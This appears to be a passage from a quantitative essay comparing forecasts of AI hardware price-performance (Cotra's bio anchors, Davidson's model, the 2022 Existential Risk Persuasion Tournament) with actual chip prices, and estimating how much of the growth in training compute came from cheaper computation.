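| Owned A100 to owned B200, FP16 on both | 20% | 2.5 times |
| Owned A100 in FP16 to owned B200 in FP8 | 38% | 4.9 times |
| Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, FP16 (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 41% | 5.7 times |
| AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, adjusted for format (Epoch AI) | 49% | 7.3 times |

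The forecast is near the middle of these results. Its doubling time is almost identical to the 2.46 years in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, although that study measured FP32. Owners who moved from FP16 to FP8 gained slightly more than Cotra predicted, but those who stayed with FP16 gained 2.5-fold, well short of her prediction. The A100's price in these rows dates from 2023, so owners' gains were larger if it cost more in 2020.

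The largest gap in the table, 7.3 against 4.0, is a factor of 1.8, and Cotra's estimate of the error in her starting point is five times as large.

A small error in the rate would matter more over a longer period. Cotra's model uses a single doubling time. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research, cited in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, thought this made the model overconfident and would have preferred a range of values for the price trend and for algorithmic progress. From 2025 to 2050, FLOP per dollar grows about 140-fold with a doubling time of 3.5 years, 1,000-fold with 2.5 years and 5,800-fold with 2 years. Cotra considered all three rates plausible enough to discuss, but the model's output doesn't show that the fastest produces about 40 times as much growth as the slowest.

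### Davidson's model and Crox's update

Cotra treated hardware progress as a trend that continues at its own pace. In her 2022 update she called this a weakness, since profitable AI systems would attract more investment in chip research, which could speed up progress. Tom Davidson, whose work she credits there, published a model in 2023 that includes this effect. In the model, each doubling of research effort produces a certain number of doublings in performance, so faster growth in research effort means faster progress. If that number is 1.25 and research effort grows 2.4-fold a year, performance triples each year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). AI systems that do some of the research speed up progress further. According to Astral Codex Ten, these changes moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043.

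In 2025 John Crox replaced Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements, which showed hardware becoming 35% to 60% more cost-effective each year. The low end of that range is close to Cotra's 32%. The large changes were in algorithms and training compute. The new growth rates moved Davidson's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also concluded from the abilities of existing AI systems that full automation would need far less compute than Davidson had assumed, and the two changes together moved the date to around 2030.

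### How close Cotra's hardware forecast was

In 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used Crox's work to explain why Cotra's dates now look about twenty years too late. He judged Cotra and Davidson "pretty close" on spending and FLOP per dollar, and attributed most of the error to underestimating algorithmic progress. They expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Epoch AI measured 3 times. They expected effective compute, which counts both hardware and algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

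"Close" is a fair description of the hardware forecast's growth rate, which is what Alexander compares, but not of the level Cotra predicted in 2020. Her original figure for 2025 was too low by a factor of about 5 to 16 for developers that owned their Nvidia chips, before counting their other costs. Her revised figure was within a factor of about two for most of these developers.

His overall conclusion still holds after this correction, because an error in the starting level matters less than an error in the growth rate. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it takes about 21 months to make up for a starting point 9.4 times too low. At the actual rate of 10.7-fold, it takes less than a year. But the error in algorithmic progress compounds, so if the yearly gain is 3-fold instead of 1.3-fold, the forecast is 65 times too low after five years.

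Algorithms explain only part of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7, leaving a shortfall of about 1.3 times a year. Alexander points out that Cotra left out the growing length of training runs. But length is a separate factor only when spending means the cost of buying chips. Cotra priced running time, so a run that lasts twice as long on the same chips already costs twice as much in her model. The same growth can therefore count as longer runs or larger budgets, depending on how spending is measured.

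Alexander also revisits an objection by the blogger Nostalgebraist, who argued that Cotra's model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. The objection is too strong as a claim about transistors, which account for only a factor of 3 in her 144-fold list. It is more convincing as a claim about computation per dollar, because her forecast for the middle of the century needs that to keep doubling for decades, including after designers have used up the gains from specialisation and shorter number formats. The first five years couldn't test this, because those gains were still arriving.

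## The 2022 forecasting tournament's question on the price of a gigaFLOPS

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. According to Bridget Williams, who co-wrote one of the analyses of the results, 89 were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 80 were experts.

Question 47 asked for the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of one GFLOPS (a billion FLOP/s) on a widely used processor by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The price had to be the chip's retail price at release, so discounts for large buyers didn't count. The 2024 forecast should have been much easier than those of Moravec, Kurzweil or Cotra, because it looked only about two years ahead. The superforecasters' median was still several times too high, mainly because many of them started from old prices.

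### The forecasts

To compare the answers with Cotra's forecast, Hadshar converted them to FLOP per dollar. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷, with a 90% range of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸. The median was about a fifth of Cotra's revised figure for 2025. In the median forecast, the price halves every 4.1 years between 2024 and 2050, with a range of 2.6 to 7.5 years. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question used in this comparison.

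Converting a price per GFLOPS into FLOP per dollar requires an assumption about how long and how heavily the buyer uses the chip:

FLOP per dollar = 10⁹ × seconds of use × utilisation / price of one GFLOPS

The table works backwards from the converted forecasts for 2024 to the price of one GFLOPS.

| Assumed use of the chip | Low end of the range | Median | High end of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
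| 1 year at full speed | 2.1 cents | 4.5 cents | 8.8 cents |
| 3.9 years at 40% utilisation | 3.3 cents | 7.0 cents | 13.7 cents |
| 3.9 years at full speed | 8.2 cents | 17.6 cents | 34.2 cents |

The comparisons below use the middle row because it assumes the same lifetime and utilisation as the earlier estimates for owned chips. On those assumptions, the median price falls from 7 cents in 2024 to 2.5 cents in 2030 and 0.09 cents in 2050, halving every 4.1 years.

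The experts were more optimistic about computing. Hadshar found that their answers to the tournament's questions on hardware, spending and algorithms tended to be closer to Cotra's by about a factor of ten, and more spread out. Between 14 and 21 experts answered each question, but only five or six of them specialised in AI.

Putting the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model lowers the chance that the compute for transformative AI is affordable by 2050 from about 46% to about 20%. The two main causes are the superforecasters' expectation that spending on the biggest training runs would grow slowly, which has the larger effect, and their forecast of a slower fall in hardware prices.

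### An outdated price list

Each team of forecasters wrote a summary of its members' arguments. One team recorded that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. Many had relied only on an outdated price list in a Wikipedia article that the question's description cited. As a result, most forecasters predicted future prices higher than those already available. The team thought this fully explained why its members disagreed so widely about 2024. A second team also complained of "erroneous inputs", as well as few forecasters and few arguments.

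The first team added that Wikipedia's editors had recently updated the article but still left out Nvidia's data-centre chips, such as the H100. That omission probably mattered less than the age of the prices. At $30,000, the H100 costs about 40 cents per GFLOPS (in 2021 dollars) in FP32 and 2.7 cents in FP16, while the RTX 4090 graphics card, which went on sale during the tournament, cost 1.8 cents in FP32. Adding the H100 to the list would have lowered the best price only for someone counting 8-bit operations.

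The forecasts also lagged behind prices recorded years earlier. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was about twice AI Impacts' 2017 figure of 3 cents per GFLOPS (3.3 cents in 2021 dollars). The comparison depends on the chip life and utilisation assumed in the conversion, but at 40% utilisation the median is above the 2017 price for any chip life longer than about 22 months.

Other forecasters expected similar prices in 2018. In Metaculus' *What will be the lowest tabulated cost of a teraflop* (2018), the median forecast of 47 people for that year was $26.50 per teraflop, or 2.7 cents per GFLOPS. Metaculus later resolved the question as ambiguous, so even people who specialise in writing forecasting questions had trouble determining this price.

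The forecasters in 2022 were not unusually careless, since AI Impacts had itself made a larger error. *2015 FLOPS prices* (2018) reports that the lowest price AI Impacts could find in April 2015 was about $3 per GFLOPS, but records AI Impacts collected later show prices below $1 since 2008. AI Impacts could not explain the difference. It later estimated that the 2015 figure was 10 to 100 times too high for GPUs, which equals 8 to 17 years of hardware progress at a doubling time of 2.5 years.

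### The reasons participants gave

The arguments for high prices were mostly that Moore's law was faltering. One team cited the 2021 edition of *More Moore*, a chip industry roadmap, and others pointed to slower progress since 2010, physical limits on manufacturing and limits to how far a GPU can divide up its work. These are reasonable concerns about transistors, but they are much weaker evidence about the price of a GFLOPS over two years, since designers had repeatedly raised arithmetic per transistor while transistor progress slowed.

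One team expected FLOP/s ratings to level off while memory kept improving, and gave Apple's M1 and M2 chips as examples. In Nvidia's data-centre chips, however, arithmetic speed has improved much faster than memory bandwidth. Another team listed weak demand for more efficient chips as a possible cause of slow progress. Demand instead grew so much that four-year-old chips became more expensive to rent in 2026.

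A second set of arguments extrapolated from past price trends. One team cited a tenfold improvement per decade, or a doubling every three years, and thought the older pace of a tenfold gain every four or eight years might return. The median forecast was more pessimistic than any of these trends. It had the price halving every 4.1 years, which is a tenfold gain every 13.6 years. From 2024 to 2050, the price would fall about 80-fold under the median forecast, compared with about 400-fold at a tenfold gain per decade.

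The remaining arguments for low prices relied on new technology, including optical, quantum and reversible computing and three-dimensional circuits. One team, drawing on Cotra's report, suggested that such technology could bring back doubling times of one or two years after 2040. Another thought advanced AI might find ways to make computing cheaper. None of these developments could affect a price in 2024, and the arguments gave forecasters little reason to check their starting figures.

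Some teams also thought that a war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced chips, could raise prices, and that falling energy costs after the pandemic could lower them.

The forecasts did not account for shorter number formats or closer specialisation for neural networks, both of which Cotra relied on. Hadshar considers them irrelevant to the question as asked. That is fair if a GFLOPS means a fixed kind of arithmetic, but then even a perfectly accurate forecast would have understated how much training computation a dollar bought.

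### The 2024 forecast against real chips

The next table compares the 7-cent median with chips on sale by the end of 2024. It uses the prices and dense peak rates given earlier, with $30,000 for the H100 and $35,000 for the B200, and converts all prices to 2021 dollars.

| Chip | Number format | Price of one GFLOPS | Forecast divided by actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | FP32, ordinary units | 40 cents | 0.2 |
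| Ryzen 9 9950X (CPU) | FP32 | 12.7 cents | 0.6 |
| RTX 4090 | FP32 | 1.8 cents | 3.9 |
| RX 7600 | FP32 | 1.1 cents | 6.3 |
| H100 | FP16 | 2.7 cents | 2.6 |
| H100 | FP8 | 1.3 cents | 5.2 |
| B200 | FP8 | 0.7 cents | 10 |
| RTX 4090 | FP8 | 0.2 cents | 31 |

The question was about the lowest price, so the RX 7600 is the fairest test in FP32, and by that test the forecast was about six times too high. AMD's rating for the card assumes that each arithmetic unit carries out two instructions at once, which isn't possible with many programs. A reader who rejects that rating can use the RTX 4090 instead, which makes the forecast about four times too high.

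All the ratios fall by about a third if the conversion assumed one year of use at full speed, and rise 2.5-fold if it assumed 3.9 years. In FP32, the median was too high unless the chip's lifetime use was equivalent to less than three months at full speed. Under the middle assumption, even the optimistic end of the superforecasters' range, 3.3 cents, was three times the RX 7600's price.

The forecast for 2030 also looks too high. If the price halves steadily every 4.1 years, it reaches 2.5 cents per gigaFLOPS in 2030. The RX 7600 launched in 2023 at less than half that price per gigaFLOPS, a level the forecast path doesn't reach until 2035.

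In July 2023, Hadshar reached a similar conclusion using Epoch AI's estimate of the best GPU price-performance at the time, 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. This was six times the superforecasters' median forecast and almost three times the optimistic end of their range.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Question 47, on the price of a GFLOPS, may be one of them. The summary in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives no result for it, but refers to "other AI progress indicators" without listing them. The scores above are new calculations, not the institute's.

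The tournament's other reported results make general pessimism about technology an unlikely explanation for the hardware forecast. Participants underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, for example, gave only a 2.3% chance to the gold-medal performance that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. But participants were too optimistic about clean energy. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the actual price was $7.50.

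### Old prices and slow trends

Individual participants also did no better on the resolved questions than a simple program that extended the current trend. For question 47, extending the trend from an up-to-date price would have worked very well. The RTX 4090 cost 1.8 cents per GFLOPS in October 2022, when participants could still change their answers. The table shows what a forecaster would have predicted for the end of 2024 from that price and from a 7-cent forecast.

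| Method | Price at the end of 2024 | Compared with the RX 7600's 1.1 cents |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 price, halving every 2.5 years | 1.0 cents | 13% too low |
| RTX 4090 price, halving every 4.1 years | 1.2 cents | 10% too high |
| Superforecasters' median | 7.0 cents | 6.3 times too high |

Both growth rates give good estimates for 2024 because they diverge little over two years, so nearly all of the error that year came from the wrong starting price. That was also the easier mistake to fix, since checking the price and specifications of one current graphics card would have removed most of it.

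The growth rate matters more over longer periods. If prices keep halving every 2.5 years, close to the measured rate for GPUs in FP32, a forecast that assumes 4.1 years will be too high by a factor of about 20 by 2050, even if its 2022 starting price is exact. After about 17 years, the error from the wrong halving time exceeds that from a sixfold mistake in the starting price.

The two errors are also hard to separate in the tournament's results, because the 4.1-year halving time is calculated from the forecasts for 2024 and 2050. If participants extended a trend from old prices, both forecasts would be too high by the same factor, and the halving time would be unaffected. If they judged the 2050 price separately, only the 2024 forecast would be too high, and the implied halving time would be too short. With a 2024 price six times lower and the same 2050 forecast, the price would halve every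 seven years.

Better-maintained price lists reduce the first problem, but forecasters must still choose a number format. The statistics site Our World in Data (2025) charts inflation-adjusted GPU price-performance at peak FP32 speed and notes that modern training typically uses faster, less precise formats. A forecaster using a current figure from that chart would avoid the tournament's mistake but could still underestimate the arithmetic available for training, by a factor of 15 for an H100 running in FP16.

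## How much of the growth in training compute came from cheaper computation

Developers can increase training compute without cheaper computation by buying more chips, running them for longer or using more of their capacity. From 2012 to 2026, the training compute of the largest known runs grew about two-billion-fold, mostly because developers spent more. Cheaper computation accounts for about a seventh of the doublings over the whole period and about a quarter at recent growth rates.

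### From AlexNet to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* puts AlexNet's training compute at about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, based on a count of the operations for each image.

As of late 2026, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, has the largest known training compute of any model. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026) puts it at almost 10²⁷ operations, more than 50 million times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-1 in 2018. Epoch AI had earlier listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

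The growth between AlexNet and Astra is the product of the growth in four quantities:

training compute = spending on chips × FLOP/s per dollar × training time × utilisation

OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to pre-train Astra, according to 吕's *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes Nvidia's chief executive saying they were Grace Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB200. At $37,000 each, 100,000 of them would cost $3.7 billion.

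OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the length of the run or its utilisation. The table assumes 40% utilisation and FP16 arithmetic, and derives the training time from the total. The factors multiply, so the table also counts them in doublings, which can be added and are easy to compare.

| Factor | AlexNet | GPT-6 Astra | Growth | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | $998 | $3.7 billion | 3.7 million times | 21.8 |
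| Peak FLOP/s per dollar | 3.2 billion (FP32) | 61 billion (FP16) | 19 times | 4.3 |
| Training time | 5.5 days | 129 days | 23 times | 4.6 |
| Utilisation | 31% | 40% | 1.3 times | 0.4 |
| Training compute | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.1 billion times | 31 |

Spending accounts for 70% of the doublings in training compute and cheaper computation for 14%. If OpenAI trained Astra in FP8 instead, the run took about 64 days and computation per dollar grew 38-fold, which raises the share from cheaper computation to 17%. Ending with Grok 4 instead of Astra would remove only one of the 31 doublings.

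The $3.7 billion is the price of the chips, which OpenAI can reuse for other work. Spreading that price over 3.9 years of continuous use makes the chip cost of a 129-day run about $335 million. AlexNet's chip cost, calculated the same way, was under $4. Under this method, longer runs count as higher spending, which raises spending's share of the growth to 85% and leaves 14% for cheaper computation.

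A 19-fold gain in 14 years is a doubling every 3.3 years, slower than most published trends for GPUs. This is partly because AlexNet's developers used gaming cards, while OpenAI used data-centre chips, on which Nvidia earns a much higher margin.

The largest run is also a poor guide to what other developers need. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. Some of these were among the most capable models available. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

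The total for a final run also excludes the experiments that precede it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

### OpenAI's 2018 analysis

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) drew wide attention to this growth. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years would have given only sevenfold growth.

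OpenAI attributed part of the growth in training compute to GPUs and TPUs performing more operations per second for a given price. It gave more weight to researchers finding ways to use many chips at once and being willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most large runs used one to eight GPUs rated at 1 to 2 trillion FLOP/s each. From 2014 to 2016, the largest used 10 to 100 GPUs rated at 5 to 10 trillion FLOP/s each. The number of chips therefore rose about tenfold, and the speed of each chip about fivefold.

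The number of chips used in training depended on how well the work could be divided among them, as well as on money. Until 2016, dividing the training examples among more chips brought diminishing returns, so a larger budget would have bought little extra useful training. Researchers then found that they could process much larger batches of examples at once, and faster links between chips made large groups more useful.

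If training compute and computation per dollar both grow at constant rates, the share of the growth in training compute that came from cheaper computation is the doubling time of training compute divided by the doubling time of computation per dollar. If training compute doubles every 3.4 months and computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, that share is 11%. Adding a one-time fourfold gain from matrix units would raise it to about 22% for the period OpenAI studied.

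*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) called the growth "astoundingly fast", but that pace did not last. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system at the top of OpenAI's chart, took about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP in 2017. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run in September 2026 would have taken about 4 × 10³² FLOP, about 400,000 times as many as Astra took. OpenAI had said only that growth could continue for several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough, and had warned that cost would eventually limit the number of chips.

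OpenAI later extended its data back to 1959 and found a very different pattern before 2012, with training compute doubling about every two years. Computation per dollar doubled about every 2.3 years over the same period. Cheaper hardware could therefore account for 87% of the growth rate of training compute, and larger budgets and everything else would account for the remaining increase of about 11-fold over 53 years. The price of computing alone would have predicted training compute fairly well before 2012. The older totals are accurate only to within about a factor of ten, but this hardly affects the growth rate over so long a period.

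### Current growth rates

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model used older figures, in which training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, spending grew about 2.5-fold, and hardware cost-effectiveness improved by 35% to 60%.

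The newer figures are consistent, since 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2. The older ones fall short of the estimated growth in compute, because even the highest hardware rate gives only 2.5 × 1.6, or fourfold growth. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gave a similar rate of spending growth, 2.4-fold a year. Longer training runs can't explain the shortfall, since the spending measure already includes the cost of the chip time each run uses. The estimates probably cover different periods and sets of models.

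If hardware price-performance grows at a yearly rate *g* and training compute is multiplied by *G* each year, then:

hardware's share = ln(1 + *g*) / ln *G*

For a 40% gain in hardware price-performance and 4.5-fold growth in training compute, the share is 0.336 / 1.504, or 22%. The next table shows how the share varies with the two rates.

| Growth in training compute per year | Growth in computation per dollar per year | Hardware's share |
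|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 35% | 19% |
| 4.5 times | 40% | 22% |
| 5 times | 49% | 25% |
| 4 times | 60% | 34% |
| 5 times | 92% (49% plus a move from BF16 to FP8) | 41% |

The last row applies only while a developer is changing formats. In the other rows, hardware contributes between a fifth and a third.

These shares probably overstate the contribution of cheaper chips, because chips make up only about half of training costs, and the rest goes to other hardware and energy. If those other costs per FLOP did not fall, a 49% gain in chip price-performance would reduce the total cost per FLOP by only 16% in the first year, and cheaper hardware would account for 11% of fivefold growth in compute instead of 25%. Since newer chips also use less energy per operation, the true share should lie between the two.

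Even a small share of the growth can make a large difference to the final amount of compute. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year for ten years, a 40% yearly hardware gain multiplies it by 29, while larger budgets and any other factors multiply it by about 118,000. Without the hardware gain, developers with the same budgets would end the decade with one twenty-ninth of the compute.

Longer training runs have also added to the growth, but they can't do so for much longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and that on current trends developers will reach this limit around 2027. If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, the growth in training compute would slow from 5-fold to 3.6-fold a year, and the hardware share would rise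 from 25% to 31%. Developers could compensate by using more chips. PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online after Astra, about four times as many as OpenAI used for that model.

OpenAI's training compute has already grown more slowly than the industry trend. Bhatia puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023, so Astra used about 48 times as much three and a half years later. That is threefold growth a year, of which a 49% annual hardware gain accounts for 36%.

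### Three hardware anchors compared with actual prices

A forecaster in 2012 who wanted to predict computation per dollar in 2025 could have extended several different trends. The next comparison starts with the GTX 580 at its $499 launch price and ends with the GB200 at $37,000. Between these chips, peak FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price rose 19-fold from FP32 to FP16, or 38-fold from FP32 to FP8. The three anchors are:

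- **CPU performance in the 2010s.** This uses the textbook rates for ordinary programs, 12% a year until 2015 and 9% afterwards, and assumes that CPU prices stayed the same.
- **A doubling every two years.** This applies the usual rate of Moore's law to computation per dollar.
- **AI Impacts' 2017 trend for GPUs in FP32.** This doubled every 3.0 to 4.8 years.

The last two columns show the error with and without the one-time jump from CPUs to GPUs. A forecaster who started with the GTX 580 had already counted that jump, but one who started with Intel's Core i7-2600K missed another factor of 4.6. Each range runs from FP16 to FP8 in 2025, and the range for the 2017 trend also covers both doubling times.

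| Anchor | Predicted growth, 2012–2025 | Error starting from the GPU | Error starting from the CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU performance in the 2010s | 3.3 times | 6 to 12 times too low | 27 to 53 times too low |
| Doubling every two years | 91 times | 2.4 to 4.7 times too high | From about right to 2 times too low |
| 2017 trend, FP32 | 6.5 to 20 times | From about right to 6 times too low | 4 to 27 times too low |

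Forecasters who relied on CPU performance would therefore have badly underestimated the hardware available for training. Those who assumed a doubling every two years would have overestimated it if they started from a GPU, but they would have come close if they started from a CPU, because missing the jump from CPUs to GPUs would have offset their overly high growth rate.

The start date adds some uncertainty because the GTX 580's price is from November 2010, and newer cards probably offered more for the money by late 2012. At a 2.5-year doubling time, correcting for this would divide the measured growth by about 1.6. The CPU anchor would then be only 4 to 7 times too low from a GPU starting point, and the two-year doubling would be 4 to 8 times too high.

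The price basis matters even more. At Google's procurement cost of $12,000 for a TPU v7, FP8 arithmetic per dollar was about 120 times that of the GTX 580 in FP32. Doubling every two years from the GTX 580 gives a slightly lower figure, while the CPU anchor gives one that is too low by a factor of 36, or about 170 including the jump.

AI Impacts published its trend in 2017, so a fairer test starts that year rather than in 2012. The lowest price it recorded in 2017 was 3 cents per billion FLOP/s, or 33 billion FLOP/s per dollar. Extending the trend from there gives 106 to 212 billion for 2025, compared with 61 billion for the GB200 in FP16 and 122 billion in FP8. The slow trend therefore did not lead to an underestimate of the performance per dollar available to Nvidia's data-centre customers. Starting from the price of a cheap graphics card made up for leaving out matrix units and shorter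 number formats.

Underestimating computation per dollar delays a forecast's predicted dates by less than the size of the error suggests, if the other factors are right. When training compute grows fivefold a year, a 12-fold underestimate makes the predicted date about a year and a half too late, and a 53-fold underestimate makes it two and a half years too late. Someone who predicted hardware perfectly but kept the chip budget at AlexNet's $1,000 would have underestimated Astra's training compute by a factor of 3.7 million, which is more than nine years of growth at the same rate.

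### Whether cheaper chips caused the spending

Dividing the growth into separate factors doesn't explain why developers spent more. If they spent more because each dollar bought more computation, then hardware improvements also caused some of the growth in spending.

In a simple model of this effect, spending is proportional to *P*^ε, where *P* is computation per dollar and ε measures how strongly buyers respond to it. The compute buyers can afford is spending times *P*, so it is proportional to *P*^(1 + ε), and hardware's share of compute growth becomes (1 + ε) times the share calculated above. If ε is 1, doubling computation per dollar also doubles spending, and hardware's share at Epoch AI's current rates rises from 25% to 50%. Cheaper computation would explain all of the growth in training costs only if ε were about 3.1, which means that a 10% gain in computation per dollar would raise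 spending by about 35%.

Some of the spending probably depended on cheaper computation. AlexNet showed what neural networks could do on $1,000 worth of GTX 580 graphics cards, which a university group could afford. Matching the peak FP16 speed of the 100,000 chips used to train Astra would have taken about 142 million GTX 580s, at a cost of $71 billion. OpenAI would hardly have attempted the run at that price.

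However, the history before 2012 is hard to reconcile with the idea that spending rises strongly and steadily as prices fall. Computation per dollar rose several million-fold between 1959 and 2012, yet by OpenAI's figures spending per training run grew very little. From AlexNet to Astra, computation per dollar rose only 19-fold, while spending on chips rose 3.7 million-fold. Something else must have changed, most likely the results that larger networks achieved and the methods available for training them on many chips.

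Epoch AI's sales data suggest the same conclusion. Summed across the chips it tracks, spending rose sevenfold in 15 months, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $26.9 billion in the second quarter of 2024 (both in 2025 dollars), while average performance per dollar rose only 6%. Over the next 18 months, performance per dollar rose 2.4-fold and spending only 2.2-fold. If cheaper computation had been the immediate cause of the growth in spending, spending should have grown faster in the second period. *Trends in AI* instead links the surge in 2023 to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

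These data can't rule out a slower response to falling prices. Companies may have been acting on price falls from earlier years or preparing for chips they expected to buy later. Supply shortages also limited what they could buy, and the totals include chips for running models as well as training them. Buyers may also have chosen the H100 because each chip was much faster than an A100, which let them train larger models without linking as many chips together.

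Spending also affects the price of computation. Large sales pay for the design of better chips, an effect Davidson included in his model, but strong demand can also raise prices, as it did for H100 rentals in 2026. Some of the hardware gain therefore results from higher spending, so hardware can't be treated as the original cause of both. The calculated share of about a quarter is best read as the direct effect of cheaper computation at current growth rates. The full effect was probably larger, but there is little evidence in the sales data that cheaper computation caused most of the spending.
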